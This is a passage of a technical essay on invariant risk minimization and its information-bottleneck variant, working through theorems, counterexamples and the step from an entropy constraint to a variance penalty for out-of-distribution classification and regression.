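where $F$ denotes the set of linear classifiers with the lowest 0-1 error. In the animal example, test cows at $(3, t)$ and test camels at $(-3, t)$ have new values, but every line that separates the training animals also separates these. The condition therefore holds although overlap does not. An animal at $(1, -5)$ breaks both. When the invariant features are strictly separable, overlap implies Deng and Jia's condition, so theirs is the weaker of the two. It is also closer to what the theory needs, though it depends on the labels in the test environments, which a practitioner would not normally have.

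Neither condition restricts the spurious features, and here ERM and IRM run into trouble. Ahuja and colleagues assume that the invariant features are bounded, strictly separable and satisfy overlap, and that the spurious features are bounded in training. They then prove two results:

- If joint support overlap holds, every solution of ERM and of IRM generalizes to all allowed environments.
- If the spurious features can take arbitrary new values, ERM and IRM both fail, and no classifier with a nonzero spurious weight generalizes.

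The positive result requires a solution to have the lowest possible error $q$ in every training environment. Such a solution agrees with the true rule wherever there are training data, except perhaps on a set of probability zero. Under joint overlap, all test data fall in that region, so a classifier can succeed even if it uses the background. In the two-feature example, the weights 1 and 0.5 give no errors when the correlation reverses completely, as long as $X_{spu}$ remains 0 or 1. A reversed correlation therefore does not harm an exact solution if the training data included a few cows on sand.

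The negative result holds because, for any classifier with a nonzero spurious weight, increasing or decreasing the spurious feature far enough flips the prediction. The classifier then fails in an environment concentrated at that point. By the margin argument, the solutions of both ERM and IRM include such classifiers. ERM and IRM fail in the sense that their objectives do not exclude these bad solutions, though their solution sets also contain the good one, which has no spurious weight.

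The size of the shift also matters, since the proof allows the spurious feature to take any value when there is no overlap. With weights of 1 and 0.5, a greenness of 1.2 causes no errors, and the first errors appear at 1.5. With weights of 1 and 0.99, which also fit the training data perfectly, errors begin just above 1.

The theorem fits some of the image datasets better than others. In the version of COCO with coloured backgrounds, the test backgrounds have colours that never occur in training, which is the shift the negative result describes. In the ten-class CS-CMNIST, if the random colours in training come from the full set of ten, every digit occurs in every colour, and the theorem predicts that exact solutions succeed. Networks trained with ERM and IRM still make many errors on this dataset, so new colours cannot explain those errors.

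### Why linear regression is easier

IRM's guarantee for linear regression doesn't require any kind of overlap. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that every IRM solution with a nonzero representation generalizes if the label is a fixed linear function of the invariant features plus noise and there are more than $2d$ training environments in "linear general position", where $d$ is the number of input variables.

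The proof compares a candidate predictor $v$ with the invariant one, $v^*$. Let $x = v - v^*$, and let $r$ be the rank of the representation $\Phi$, the number of independent features that it passes on. For the squared error, the classifier is optimal in environment $e$ only if

$$\Phi\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \epsilon^e]\big) = 0.$$

Each environment gives one vector, the expression in brackets, that $\Phi$ must map to zero. A matrix of rank $r$ maps only a space of $d - r$ dimensions to zero. General position means that for any nonzero $x$, the vectors from all environments span more than $d - r$ dimensions. $\Phi$ cannot map all of these vectors to zero, so $x$ must be zero and the candidate is the invariant predictor. Ahuja and colleagues call the condition mild because the sets of covariance matrices that violate it have measure zero.

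These equations involve only averages of products, so they place no limit on where the test data lie. Ahuja and colleagues show this by constructing training data from independent variables distributed uniformly between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$. These variables have a variance of 1, and linear combinations of them can reproduce any required covariance matrix. Training data from a bounded region can therefore satisfy the equations, even if the test data lie far outside that region.

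The difference lies in how the loss depends on the score. In a regression on the two-feature data, the rule $x_{inv} + 0.5x_{spu} - 0.25$ has the same weights as before. Its prediction is off by 0.25 on every training input, so the squared error is 0.0625 in every environment. The risks are still equal, so a penalty on their variance would be zero. But using $x_{inv}$ alone gives zero error, and it is the only linear rule that does as long as all four inputs occur. ERM finds this rule without any penalty, and the weights 1 and 0.5 violate the IRM constraint.

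The 0-1 loss depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls on, so a range of weights gives the same loss. With squared error on a linear prediction, any change in the weights changes the predicted values. Two linear functions that agree throughout a small region with some extent in every direction agree everywhere, but two linear classifiers can assign the same labels throughout that region and different labels outside it.

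### Does gradient descent choose the right classifier?

An objective with many solutions can still work if training reliably finds a good one. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier. This is the classifier whose weight vector has the smallest Euclidean norm among those that give every training input a margin of at least 1.

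In the two-feature example, the maximum-margin classifier is the invariant one. If both features are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the smallest margin is $w_{inv} - |w_{spu}|$. A nonzero spurious weight therefore requires a larger invariant weight to keep the same margin, so the weight vector with the smallest norm has $w_{spu} = 0$.

Gradient descent takes a very long time to get there. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that the spurious weight may decline, relative to the invariant weight, only as slowly as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. One can see this by solving the equations for the exponential loss. Let $a = w_{inv} + w_{spu}$ and $b = w_{inv} - w_{spu}$, and let $p$ be the average agreement between the two features. The loss is $p e^{-a} + (1-p)e^{-b}$, and continuous gradient descent from zero weights gives

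$$a(t) = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad b(t) = \ln\big(1 + 2(1-p)t\big), \qquad \frac{w_{spu}}{w_{inv}} = \frac{a - b}{a + b}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, the ratio is 0.26 at $t = 100$, 0.13 at $t = 10{,}000$ and 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. It reaches 0.01 only at about $t = 10^{48}$. Ahuja and colleagues also show that an entropy penalty makes the ratio fall much faster.

The slowness matters more when the shift is larger. The classifier makes errors once the spurious feature exceeds the inverse of the ratio, and this threshold is about 4 at $t = 100$ and 8 at $t = 10{,}000$. In this coding, the earlier test value of 3 becomes 5, which stops causing errors at around $t = 400$. The maximum-margin reply therefore holds to some extent for moderate shifts, but not for the unlimited shifts in the theorem.

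A greater difficulty is that the maximum-margin classifier is not always the invariant one. Ahuja and colleagues warn that there is no such guarantee once the labels are noisy and the input mixes the features. Mixing alone can be enough. Keep the two features at −1 and 1, and suppose that the learner observes

$$X_1 = Z_{inv} + \tfrac12 Z_{spu}, \qquad X_2 = \tfrac{1}{10} Z_{spu}.$$

To cancel the spurious feature, a classifier must use $X_1 - 5X_2$, which gives every example a margin of 1 with weights of length 5.1. The score $2X_1 = 2Z_{inv} + Z_{spu}$ also gives margins of at least 1, with weights of length only 2. The maximum-margin classifier therefore keeps some of the spurious feature. A penalty that favours few nonzero weights would not help, because the invariant classifier uses both $X_1$ and $X_2$, while $2X_1$ uses only one of them. Ahuja and colleagues make the same general point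 about such $\ell_1$ penalties, and note that the failure of ERM and IRM extends to $\ell_1$- and $\ell_2$-regularized models.

Finite data create a further problem even without mixing. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using enough random features of each image to make the classes separable. They added one spurious feature, either $+B$ or $-B$, to represent the background, and completely reversed its relation to the label at test time. The more strongly this feature correlated with the label in training, the less accurate the maximum-margin classifier was at test time, even though the image features alone were enough to separate the classes and the spurious feature took no new values.

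*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how a model can come to rely on a spurious feature. Each input has 300 coordinates, one of which is the label itself, coded as −1 or 1. Another is a shortcut, ten times as large, that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. The rest are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, with a final training loss of around $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy was below 40%.

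A small weight on the shortcut is enough to classify most training examples because the shortcut is large. The model then uses noise to fit the exceptions, which works only for those examples. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when the exceptions are few and the shortcut and the number of noise coordinates are large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. Something similar may explain the errors on CS-CMNIST, where unusual colours are rare in training.

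Puli and colleagues propose training for equal margins instead of large ones. They prove that in their task, with fewer weights than examples, a classifier with the same margin on every example uses only the perfect feature. The result depends on one coordinate equalling the label. Suppose instead that the invariant feature is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, that the label is its sign, and that a spurious feature of −1 or 1 matches the label 90% of the time. The squared error, which pushes all margins towards 1, is lowest with weights of about 0.30 on the invariant feature and 0.33 on the spurious one. This classifier gets some training inputs wrong, such as an invariant value of 1 with a spurious value of −1.

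Other work suggests that the preference for large margins is only part of the problem. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that neural networks trained with squared error also learn shortcuts, and concludes that the maximum-margin bias is not the only cause. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved that in a simple setting, any learning rule that fits the training data perfectly violates invariance, however small its margin. They also found an algorithm that is provably invariant in the same setting but does not fit the training data perfectly.

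### Low losses and similar environments

A low training loss also weakens the IRMv1 penalty directly. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved that if the training risks add up to at most $\delta$, then in every training environment

$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|^2 \leq 2 L_\Phi\, \delta,$$

where $L_\Phi$ limits how fast the gradient changes as $w$ changes. The reason is simple. If the gradient were larger, a step of suitable length against it would bring the risk below zero, which is impossible for a non-negative loss. The constant $L_\Phi$ depends on the representation and can grow with the scale of the predictions, so a low loss does not always force the gradient to be small. In the two-feature example, though, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the weights grow.

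Yoshida and Slavakis conclude that IRMv1 gives weak protection when the training environments are very similar and spurious features allow a low loss in all of them. If the background predicts the label 99% of the time in one environment and 98% in another, a classifier based on background alone has a low loss and little penalty in both. However, the bound has no term for how similar the environments are. In fully informative data, the invariant features allow a low loss however different the environments are, so a classifier that also uses the background can still have a small penalty. Models with enough parameters to memorize noisy labels can also reach a low loss on partially informative data.

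IRM can still work well when the loss stays high. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested it on three kinds of shortcut in text. In the first, an inserted word depends on the label. In the second, a hidden variable affects both the label and an inserted word. In the third, they keep mostly texts in which some existing feature agrees with the label. They trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and reversed the shortcut at test time. The table gives the accuracy of ERM, then IRM, in percent.

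| Shortcut | Amazon reviews (helpful or not) | AG News (topic) | IMDB plots (genre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word depends on the label | 11.7, 67.2 | 41.7, 79.8 | 14.7, 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1, 63.8 | 24.4, 69.9 | 62.2, 69.1 |
| Selection of texts | 54.4, 72.1 | 75.6, 83.6 | 20.9, 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, but its accuracy on data like the training data was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points lower. When the two training environments were identical, IRM reduced to ERM. A small difference between them was often enough for IRM to begin discarding the shortcut, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

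These results do not contradict the theory, because most of the test cases are probably of the partially informative kind. In the version where the inserted word depends on the label, Grunenwald and colleagues first flipped 20% of the labels, so the word carries information about the flips, as colour does in AC-CMNIST. The hidden common cause likewise adds information that the text lacks. A linear layer on fixed features also could not fit the data perfectly. Even ERM reached at most 92.6% on data like the training data, so the risks and gradients could still differ between environments.

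Shortcuts that carry some meaning of their own were harder to remove without losing accuracy. Grunenwald and colleagues used film reviews with actors' names inserted, Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. ERM's accuracy was 87.0% when the name agreed with the review and 57.4% when it did not. With a strong penalty, IRM narrowed this gap, scoring 72.6% and 67.1%, but its accuracy on the original reviews was 71.6%, against 75.9% for ERM. A weaker penalty gave slightly better overall accuracy than ERM but left much of the reliance on names in place. Grunenwald and colleagues did not test training the whole encoder. A model trained that way might fit nearly all the training labels, and the IRMv1 penalty could then be close to zero whether or not the model used the names.

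## Choosing the lowest-entropy predictor

When the invariant features are fully informative, many classifiers can tie for the lowest error in every training environment, and neither ERM nor IRM provides a way to choose among them. Ahuja and colleagues choose the one whose output has the lowest entropy. This favors a score based on an animal's shape alone over one that combines shape with background, because the combined score varies in more ways even if both lead to the same labels.

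### The IB-IRM and IB-ERM objectives

With $m$ training environments, IB-IRM solves the problem

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} h^e(w \cdot \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{m} \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \leq r^{th}$$

and to the IRM constraint, which requires the same classifier $w$ to be optimal in every training environment. Here $h^e$ is the entropy of the output in environment $e$, and $r^{th}$ is the highest average risk that a solution may have. IB-ERM drops the IRM constraint but keeps the limit on risk.

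IRM selects the invariant predictor with the lowest risk. IB-IRM selects the one with the lowest entropy among those whose risk is low enough. Ahuja and colleagues note that their results also hold when the objective is to minimize average risk under a limit on entropy.

Deng and Jia write the same objective with the entropy of the representation $\Phi(X^e)$ rather than that of the output. The two versions differ if the representation keeps a feature that the classifier ignores, because that feature adds to the representation's entropy but not to the output's.

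In the example with two binary features, the invariant feature equals the label and the spurious feature matches the label with probability $p$. The table gives the entropy of each possible representation and the lowest error a classifier can reach with it.

| Features kept | Entropy at $p=0.9$ | Entropy at $p=0.8$ | Lowest error at $p=0.9$, $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.47 bits | 1.72 bits | 0%, 0% |
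| Invariant only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0%, 0% |
| Spurious only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 10%, 20% |
| Neither | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50%, 50% |

With $r^{th} = 0$, only the representations that include the invariant feature qualify, and the one without the spurious feature has the lower entropy. Including the background adds 0.47 bits at $p = 0.9$, which is the uncertainty left about it once the shape is known. If $r^{th}$ were 0.15, the average error of the spurious feature in these two environments, the spurious feature alone would also qualify and would tie with the invariant one at 1 bit.

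The entropy in the objective is that of the score $w \cdot \Phi(X)$, before the cut-off turns it into a label. After the cut-off, every classifier without errors outputs the correct label, so all of them would have an entropy of 1 bit, but their scores can have different entropies. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the score takes the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45 at $p = 0.9$, which gives 1.47 bits. With weights of 1 and 0.001, the four values change but their probabilities do not, so the entropy is still 1.47 bits. It falls to 1 bit only when the spurious weight is exactly zero. Gradient descent cannot minimize a quantity that changes in a single jump, so the trainable version of IB-IRM uses a smoother penalty.

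### Why compression alone can fail

IB-ERM finds the right classifier in this example, which might suggest that the invariance condition is unnecessary. Ahuja and colleagues give a counterexample in which the label depends on two invariant features:

$$Y^e \leftarrow X_1^e \oplus X_2^e \oplus N^e, \qquad X^e_{spu} \leftarrow Y^e \oplus V^e.$$

All the variables are 0 or 1. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or" (xor), so $X_1 \oplus X_2$ is 1 if the two features differ and 0 if they match. The noise $N^e$ flips the label with probability $q$ in every environment. The spurious feature copies the final label with error rate $c^e$, which varies between environments but is below $q$ in training.

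With the AC-CMNIST rates, $q = 0.25$ and $c^e$ equal to 0.1 and 0.2, a prediction from the two invariant features is wrong 25% of the time, while a prediction from the copy is wrong 10% and 20% of the time in the two environments. If the invariant features $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, together they have an entropy of 2 bits, and the copy has 1 bit. IB-ERM therefore chooses the copy, which is more accurate and has lower entropy. If the copy's error rate rises to 90% in a new environment, the classifier's error rate does too.

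The comparison of 2 bits with 1 bit assumes that a representation can only select features. A more flexible representation could compute $X_1 \oplus X_2$, which also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the result would be a tie at best. With any threshold below 0.25, the invariant features would not qualify.

The loss determines whether invariance rules out the copy. Cross-entropy and squared error are both lowest when the classifier outputs the true probability of the label. When the copy is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. No single output is optimal in both, so a representation that keeps only the copy violates the invariance constraint. Keeping all three features violates it for the same reason, as does keeping both digit and colour in AC-CMNIST. Given the two invariant features, the probability that the label is 1 is either 0.75 or 0.25, depending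 on their values, and is the same in every environment, so keeping only these two satisfies the constraint.

Under the 0-1 loss the constraint has no such effect. Among rules that use only the copy, "predict the copy" has the lowest error in both environments, because the copy matches the label with probability 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other, both above one half. The copy therefore counts as invariant, and IRM selects it over $X_1$ and $X_2$ because its average error is 15% instead of 25%. Only a training environment in which the copy is wrong more than half the time would rule it out. Ahuja and colleagues use the 0-1 loss for the classification theorems in the main part of their paper, but their argument about this example holds only for a loss that scores probabilities.

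Even then, the violation is small. A classifier that outputs 0.85 when the copy is 1 and 0.15 when it is 0 has a cross-entropy within 0.016 bits of the optimum in one environment and 0.013 bits in the other. An exact constraint still excludes this classifier, but a penalty would need a large weight to exclude it.

### An example that needs both constraints

A single dataset can contain a spurious feature that only invariance removes and another that only compression removes. Suppose that the labels of the animal photographs are sometimes wrong, and that the labelling software stamps each picture with a mark that usually matches the recorded label. In binary form,

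$$Y^e \leftarrow X^e_{inv} \oplus N^e, \qquad X^e_{back} \leftarrow X^e_{inv} \oplus V^e, \qquad X^e_{mark} \leftarrow Y^e \oplus W^e.$$

The background follows the animal's shape, as in the fully informative case. The mark follows the label, including the label's errors, so the invariant features are only partially informative. Ahuja and colleagues vary the mark's error rate between environments and keep the other rates fixed. The table uses a label noise of 0.25, a background that differs from the shape 10% of the time, and marks that are wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. Entropy and cross-entropy loss are in bits, and the table gives two figures where the environments differ.

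| Features kept | Entropy | Lowest loss | One classifier optimal in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Background | 1 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Shape and background | 1.47 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Mark | 1 | 0.47, 0.72 | No |
| Shape and mark | 1.88, 1.93 | 0.40, 0.60 | No |

IRM excludes the mark but does not separate "shape" from "shape and background", which have the same loss. An IRM solution can therefore give some weight to the background and fail if the background takes a new value at test time. When $r^{th}$ equals the ERM loss, about 0.51 bits, IB-ERM has to use the mark. Raising $r^{th}$ to 0.81 bits would not solve this, because the mark alone would then qualify and tie with the shape at 1 bit of entropy. Only IB-IRM selects the shape alone, provided that $r^{th}$ is at least 0.81 bits and below 0.88 bits. At higher thresholds, the background alone would also qualify.

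Ahuja and colleagues extend this example to any number of binary features and prove that IB-IRM succeeds where IRM fails. The label now follows a noisy linear rule on the invariant features, whose distribution is the same in every environment. Each background feature copies one invariant feature with error rate $a$, and each mark copies the label with error rate $u^e$, which differs between any two training environments. The loss is cross-entropy, the classifier may output any probabilities, and the representation selects a subset of the observed features.

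The proof considers which features the representation might keep. Suppose that it includes $k$ marks, together with some other features $F$ whose value is $f$. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the label is 1 given $F = f$. If all $k$ marks are 0, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y^e = 1 \mid F = f,\ \text{marks} = 0) = \frac{\pi\,(u^e)^k}{\pi\,(u^e)^k + (1-\pi)(1-u^e)^k}.$$

This probability strictly increases with $u^e$ as long as $\pi$ is neither 0 nor 1, which the label noise guarantees. Since $u^e$ differs between environments, the best output does too, so the representation violates the constraint. The same formula applies to a representation containing only marks, with $\pi$ as the overall frequency of label 1.

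The remaining representations contain only shape and background features, and all of these representations are invariant. Those with the lowest loss include enough shape features to determine the rule. Adding a background feature to one of them leaves the loss unchanged but raises the entropy by at least the entropy of that feature's copying errors, which is 0.47 bits at $a = 0.1$. IRM allows the extra feature, while IB-IRM excludes it when $r^{th}$ is set to the lowest loss.

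This theorem is narrower than the guarantee for fully informative features because the learner receives shape, background and mark as separate variables instead of a mixture, so it only has to select among them. The theorem is still important because it covers classification with partially informative features, where the 0-1 loss would not rule out predictors that use the marks.

### The proof for fully informative features

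For fully informative features, Ahuja and colleagues prove that every solution of IB-IRM and of IB-ERM generalizes, even if the spurious features can take arbitrary new values at test time. The invariant features must still be bounded, strictly separable and satisfy support overlap. The loss is the 0-1 loss, and $r^{th}$ equals the label noise rate $q$. The theorem also requires a particular relation between the two kinds of features in training:

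$$Z^e_{spu} \leftarrow A\,Z^e_{inv} + W^e,$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $W^e$ is bounded noise with mean zero that is independent of $Z^e_{inv}$. This is a real restriction, since Deng and Jia found other relations under which IB-IRM fails.

The proof starts from a solution that puts weight on the spurious features and constructs a better classifier that does not. Substituting the relation into the score gives

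$$\Phi_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv} + \Phi_{spu} \cdot Z^e_{spu} = \underbrace{(\Phi_{inv} + \Phi_{spu} A) \cdot Z^e_{inv}}_{U} + \underbrace{\Phi_{spu} \cdot W^e}_{V}.$$

The new classifier has the score $U$. It transfers the useful part of the spurious weight to the invariant features and drops the noise term $V$.

Deleting the spurious weight would not work. Let $Z_{inv}$ be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let the label be its sign, and let $Z_{spu} = Z_{inv} + W$, where $W$ is −½ or ½. The score $-Z_{inv} + 3Z_{spu}$ equals $2Z_{inv} + 3W$, which is −3.5 or −0.5 when $Z_{inv} = -1$ and 0.5 or 3.5 when $Z_{inv} = 1$, so it classifies all the training data correctly. Deleting the spurious term leaves $-Z_{inv}$, which is always wrong, whereas the substitution gives $2Z_{inv}$, which is always right.

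**The error does not change.** No classifier can have an error below $q$ in any environment, so a solution with an average error of at most $q$ has an error of exactly $q$ in each of them. It must therefore agree with the true rule on all the training data. If it disagreed with probability $\theta$, its error would be

$$\theta(1-q) + (1-\theta)q = q + \theta(1-2q) > q.$$

Now fix a value of the invariant features for which the true rule gives 1. The old score $U + V$ is at least zero for every value that the noise can take. Since $V$ has mean zero, averaging the old score over the noise gives $U$, and an average of numbers that are at least zero is itself at least zero. The new classifier therefore also gives 1. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the other class. (For continuous features, these statements hold except on a set of probability zero.)

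**The entropy falls.** The terms $U$ and $V$ are independent, because the invariant features are independent of the noise. Once $V$ is known, the sum $U + V$ is just $U$ shifted by a known amount, so its remaining entropy is $H(U)$. Hence

$$I(U+V;\,V) = H(U+V) - H(U+V \mid V) = H(U+V) - H(U) \geq 0.$$

Equality would require $U + V$ to be independent of $V$. But both terms are bounded, and the sum can reach its largest value only if $V$ is at its own maximum. A very large sum therefore reveals something about $V$, unless $V$ is constant. Exchanging $U$ and $V$ gives the same result for the other term, so

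$$H(U+V) > \max\{H(U),\,H(V)\}.$$

The same argument applies to differential entropy, with a small interval near the maximum in place of the largest value. In the numerical example, the old score has an entropy of 2 bits and the new score has an entropy of 1 bit.

The new classifier is allowed because it has the lowest possible error in every environment, so it automatically satisfies the invariance condition. It also has lower entropy than the supposed solution, which contradicts the assumption that the solution had the lowest entropy. Therefore no solution can put weight on the spurious features. The proof doesn't depend on the invariance condition, so it also covers IB-ERM.

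The solution agrees with the true rule on every value of the invariant features that appears in training. Support overlap means the test environments contain no other values, so the solution agrees with the true rule there too. The two can differ only outside the training support, since a slightly tilted boundary may also fit the training data.

The proof extends to several classes. It requires that the learner can recover the invariant features from the input, but not the spurious ones.

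For discrete features, Ahuja and colleagues require each component of $W^e$ to take at least two values, which is not quite enough. Suppose there are two spurious features, $Z_{inv} + W$ and $Z_{inv} - W$. The noise cancels in their sum, which is $2Z_{inv}$. A classifier could use this sum in place of the invariant feature without raising the entropy, and would fail when the spurious features changed. The theorem therefore requires noise in every combination of the spurious features that a classifier might use. Continuous noise with a joint density satisfies this.

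The two-feature example with $X_{inv}$ and $X_{spu}$ does not meet the theorem's assumption. The spurious feature takes the same two values whatever the value of $X_{inv}$, so subtracting a multiple of $X_{inv}$ from it leaves noise that depends on $X_{inv}$. The direct calculation showed that the entropy constraint still finds the right classifier, so the assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

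### Keeping the classifier from shrinking to zero

Halving all the weights changes no predictions, so the 0-1 loss stays the same. The Shannon entropy of a discrete score does not change either, because it depends on the probabilities of the values and not on their size. Differential entropy does depend on size:

$$h(cU) = h(U) + \log_2 |c|.$$

Each halving of a linear classifier's weights lowers the differential entropy of its scalar output by 1 bit. Without further restrictions, a learner could lower the objective indefinitely by shrinking the weights towards zero, whichever features the classifier used.

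The noise that Ahuja and colleagues add to the output puts a floor under the objective. To stop the weights shrinking towards that floor, they also restrict the lengths of $\Phi$ and $w$ to fixed ranges:

$$0 < \phi_{inf} \leq \|\Phi\| \leq \phi_{sup}, \qquad 0 < w_{inf} \leq \|w\| \leq w_{sup}.$$

The length bounds create a difficulty that the proof does not address, because the new classifier may be too short to satisfy them. Suppose that $Z_{inv}$ is uniform on the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, that the label is its sign, and that $W$ is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, with $Z_{spu} = Z_{inv} + W$. Let $w = 1$, and require $\Phi$ to have a length of at least 1. The score $Z_{inv}$ has a differential entropy of 1 bit, and no allowed classifier that uses only the invariant feature has less. But the score

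$$0.8 Z_{inv} - 0.6 Z_{spu} = 0.2 Z_{inv} - 0.6 W$$

also has weights of length 1 and classifies all the training data correctly. Its values lie in two intervals with a total length of 0.64, so its differential entropy is at most $\log_2 0.64$, or about −0.64 bits. A small amount of added noise does not change the order.

The lowest-entropy classifier in this example therefore uses the spurious feature to cancel most of the invariant one. It fails when $Z_{inv}$ is 1 and $Z_{spu}$ is 10. The proof would replace this classifier with $0.2Z_{inv}$, which is not allowed because its length is only 0.2.

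The gap does not affect the discrete version of the theorem, since Shannon entropy needs no length bounds. The continuous version would hold if the lower bound were on the score instead of the weights. If every training input must have a score of at least 1 on the correct side of the cut-off, the score averaged over the noise is also at least 1, so the new classifier meets the requirement whenever the old one does.

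### Why an ℓ1 penalty is no substitute

An $\ell_1$ penalty sums the absolute values of the weights on the observed inputs, which, as Ahuja and colleagues note, are not the underlying features. In the earlier mixing example, $X_1 = Z_{inv} + \tfrac12 Z_{spu}$ and $X_2 = \tfrac{1}{10} Z_{spu}$. If the two underlying features, each −1 or 1, agree 90% of the time, the penalty and the entropy constraint can select different predictors.

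| Score | In terms of the underlying features | Sum of absolute weights | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 - 5X_2$ | $Z_{inv}$ | 6 | 1 bit |
| $2X_1$ | $2Z_{inv} + Z_{spu}$ | 2 | 1.47 bits |

Both scores classify the training data correctly with a margin of 1. The $\ell_1$ penalty favours the one that uses the spurious feature, and the entropy constraint favours the invariant one. The weights depend on how the features are mixed, but the entropy depends only on the values of the score, so any other invertible mixture would leave the last column unchanged.

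### Partially informative features

The other half of the main theorem concerns linear regression with squared error, where the label noise is correlated with the spurious features in at least one training environment. Ahuja and colleagues show that IB-IRM and IRM generalize in this setting, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. The result relies on the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, which requires enough training environments in linear general position. For a representation of rank $r$ on $d$ inputs, that means more than $d - r + d/r$ environments, so higher-rank representations need fewer. Requiring more than $2d$ environments satisfies this condition for every rank.

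Under these conditions, only two predictors satisfy the invariance constraint. One is the invariant rule, and the other is the trivial predictor, which maps every input to zero and which IRM rejects for its higher risk. IB-IRM minimizes entropy instead of risk, and a constant has the lowest entropy of all, so here $r^{th}$ has to exclude it. Let $\sigma^2_\epsilon$ be the average risk of the invariant rule, which is the variance of the noise, and let $\sigma^2_Y$ be the average risk of predicting zero, which is the variance of the label. Any threshold with

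$$\sigma^2_\epsilon < r^{th} < \sigma^2_Y$$

leaves only the invariant rule. The theorem as stated also allows $r^{th} = \sigma^2_Y$, but the trivial predictor would then qualify and win.

The regression example with $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ shows how little the entropy term contributes. For a prediction $\alpha X_1 + \beta X_2$, the gradient condition of IRM becomes

$$\sigma^2\big[(\alpha+\beta)^2 + \beta^2 - (\alpha + 2\beta)\big] + \beta^2 = 0.$$

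This can hold for both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha$ is 0 or 1. The predictor $X_1$ has an average risk of 15 and the zero predictor has an average risk of 30, so any risk threshold between these leaves only $X_1$. With one candidate left, minimizing entropy has no effect, and IB-IRM gives the same answer as IRM.

Without the invariance condition, the entropy term makes the predictor worse in this example. With a risk threshold of 15, IB-ERM could choose $X_1$, but $0.295X_2$ also has an average risk of 15. Its variance is 1.8 and 3.6 in the two environments, compared with 10 and 20 for $X_1$, so its entropy is about 1.2 bits lower in each. IB-ERM therefore gives up accuracy for lower entropy and still relies on the spurious variable. With a threshold of 0.94, the lowest risk ERM can reach, IB-ERM and ERM are the same.

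Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when the kind of data is unknown, because it is the only one of the four methods that succeeds in both halves of the theorem. The recommendation is reasonable, but the two halves concern different tasks. The guarantee for fully informative features covers classification with the 0-1 loss and a threshold of $q$, while the one for partially informative features covers regression with the squared error and a threshold between two variances. For a classification problem of unknown kind, the closest result is the theorem about shapes, backgrounds and marks, which uses cross-entropy and does not allow the features to be mixed. In all three cases, the user must also choose $r^{th}$ without knowing how noisy the labels are.

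## From entropy to a variance penalty in neural networks

Training a neural network on the IB-IRM problem directly is impractical, because the differential entropy of a layer is hard to estimate and the IRM constraint is hard to check. Ahuja and colleagues therefore train with an ordinary loss plus the IRMv1 penalty and a penalty on the variance of the network's output or of a hidden layer. Their theorems apply less directly with each step from entropy to variance.

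### Deriving the loss

The derivation begins by merging the representation and the classifier. If $w$ is a single number, the pair $(w, \Phi)$ makes the same predictions as the representation $w\Phi$ followed by a classifier fixed at 1. It is therefore enough to search over $\Phi$ and require that 1 be the best multiplier in every environment. The IRMv1 penalty measures violations of this requirement. The constraints then become weighted terms:

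$$\sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 + \nu\, h^e(\Phi) \Big).$$

The weight $\nu$ has replaced the threshold $r^{th}$, so a large enough fall in entropy can now outweigh a higher risk.

A chain of upper bounds then leads from entropy to variance. With $m$ equally likely environments and natural logarithms,

$$\frac1m\sum_e h^e(\Phi) \;\leq\; h(\Phi) \;\leq\; \tfrac12 \ln\!\big(2\pi e\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\big) \;\leq\; \pi\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi).$$

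Here $h(\Phi)$ is the entropy of the outputs from all environments pooled together. It exceeds the average entropy within environments by the amount of information that the output carries about the environment, which is at most 1 bit when there are two. The middle inequality holds because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all continuous distributions with a given variance. The last one uses $\ln v \leq v - 1$, a step that Kirsch and colleagues take in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*. Ahuja and colleagues simply note that a Gaussian's entropy rises with its variance, and penalize the variance:

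$$\sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \Big).$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the trainable version of IB-ERM.

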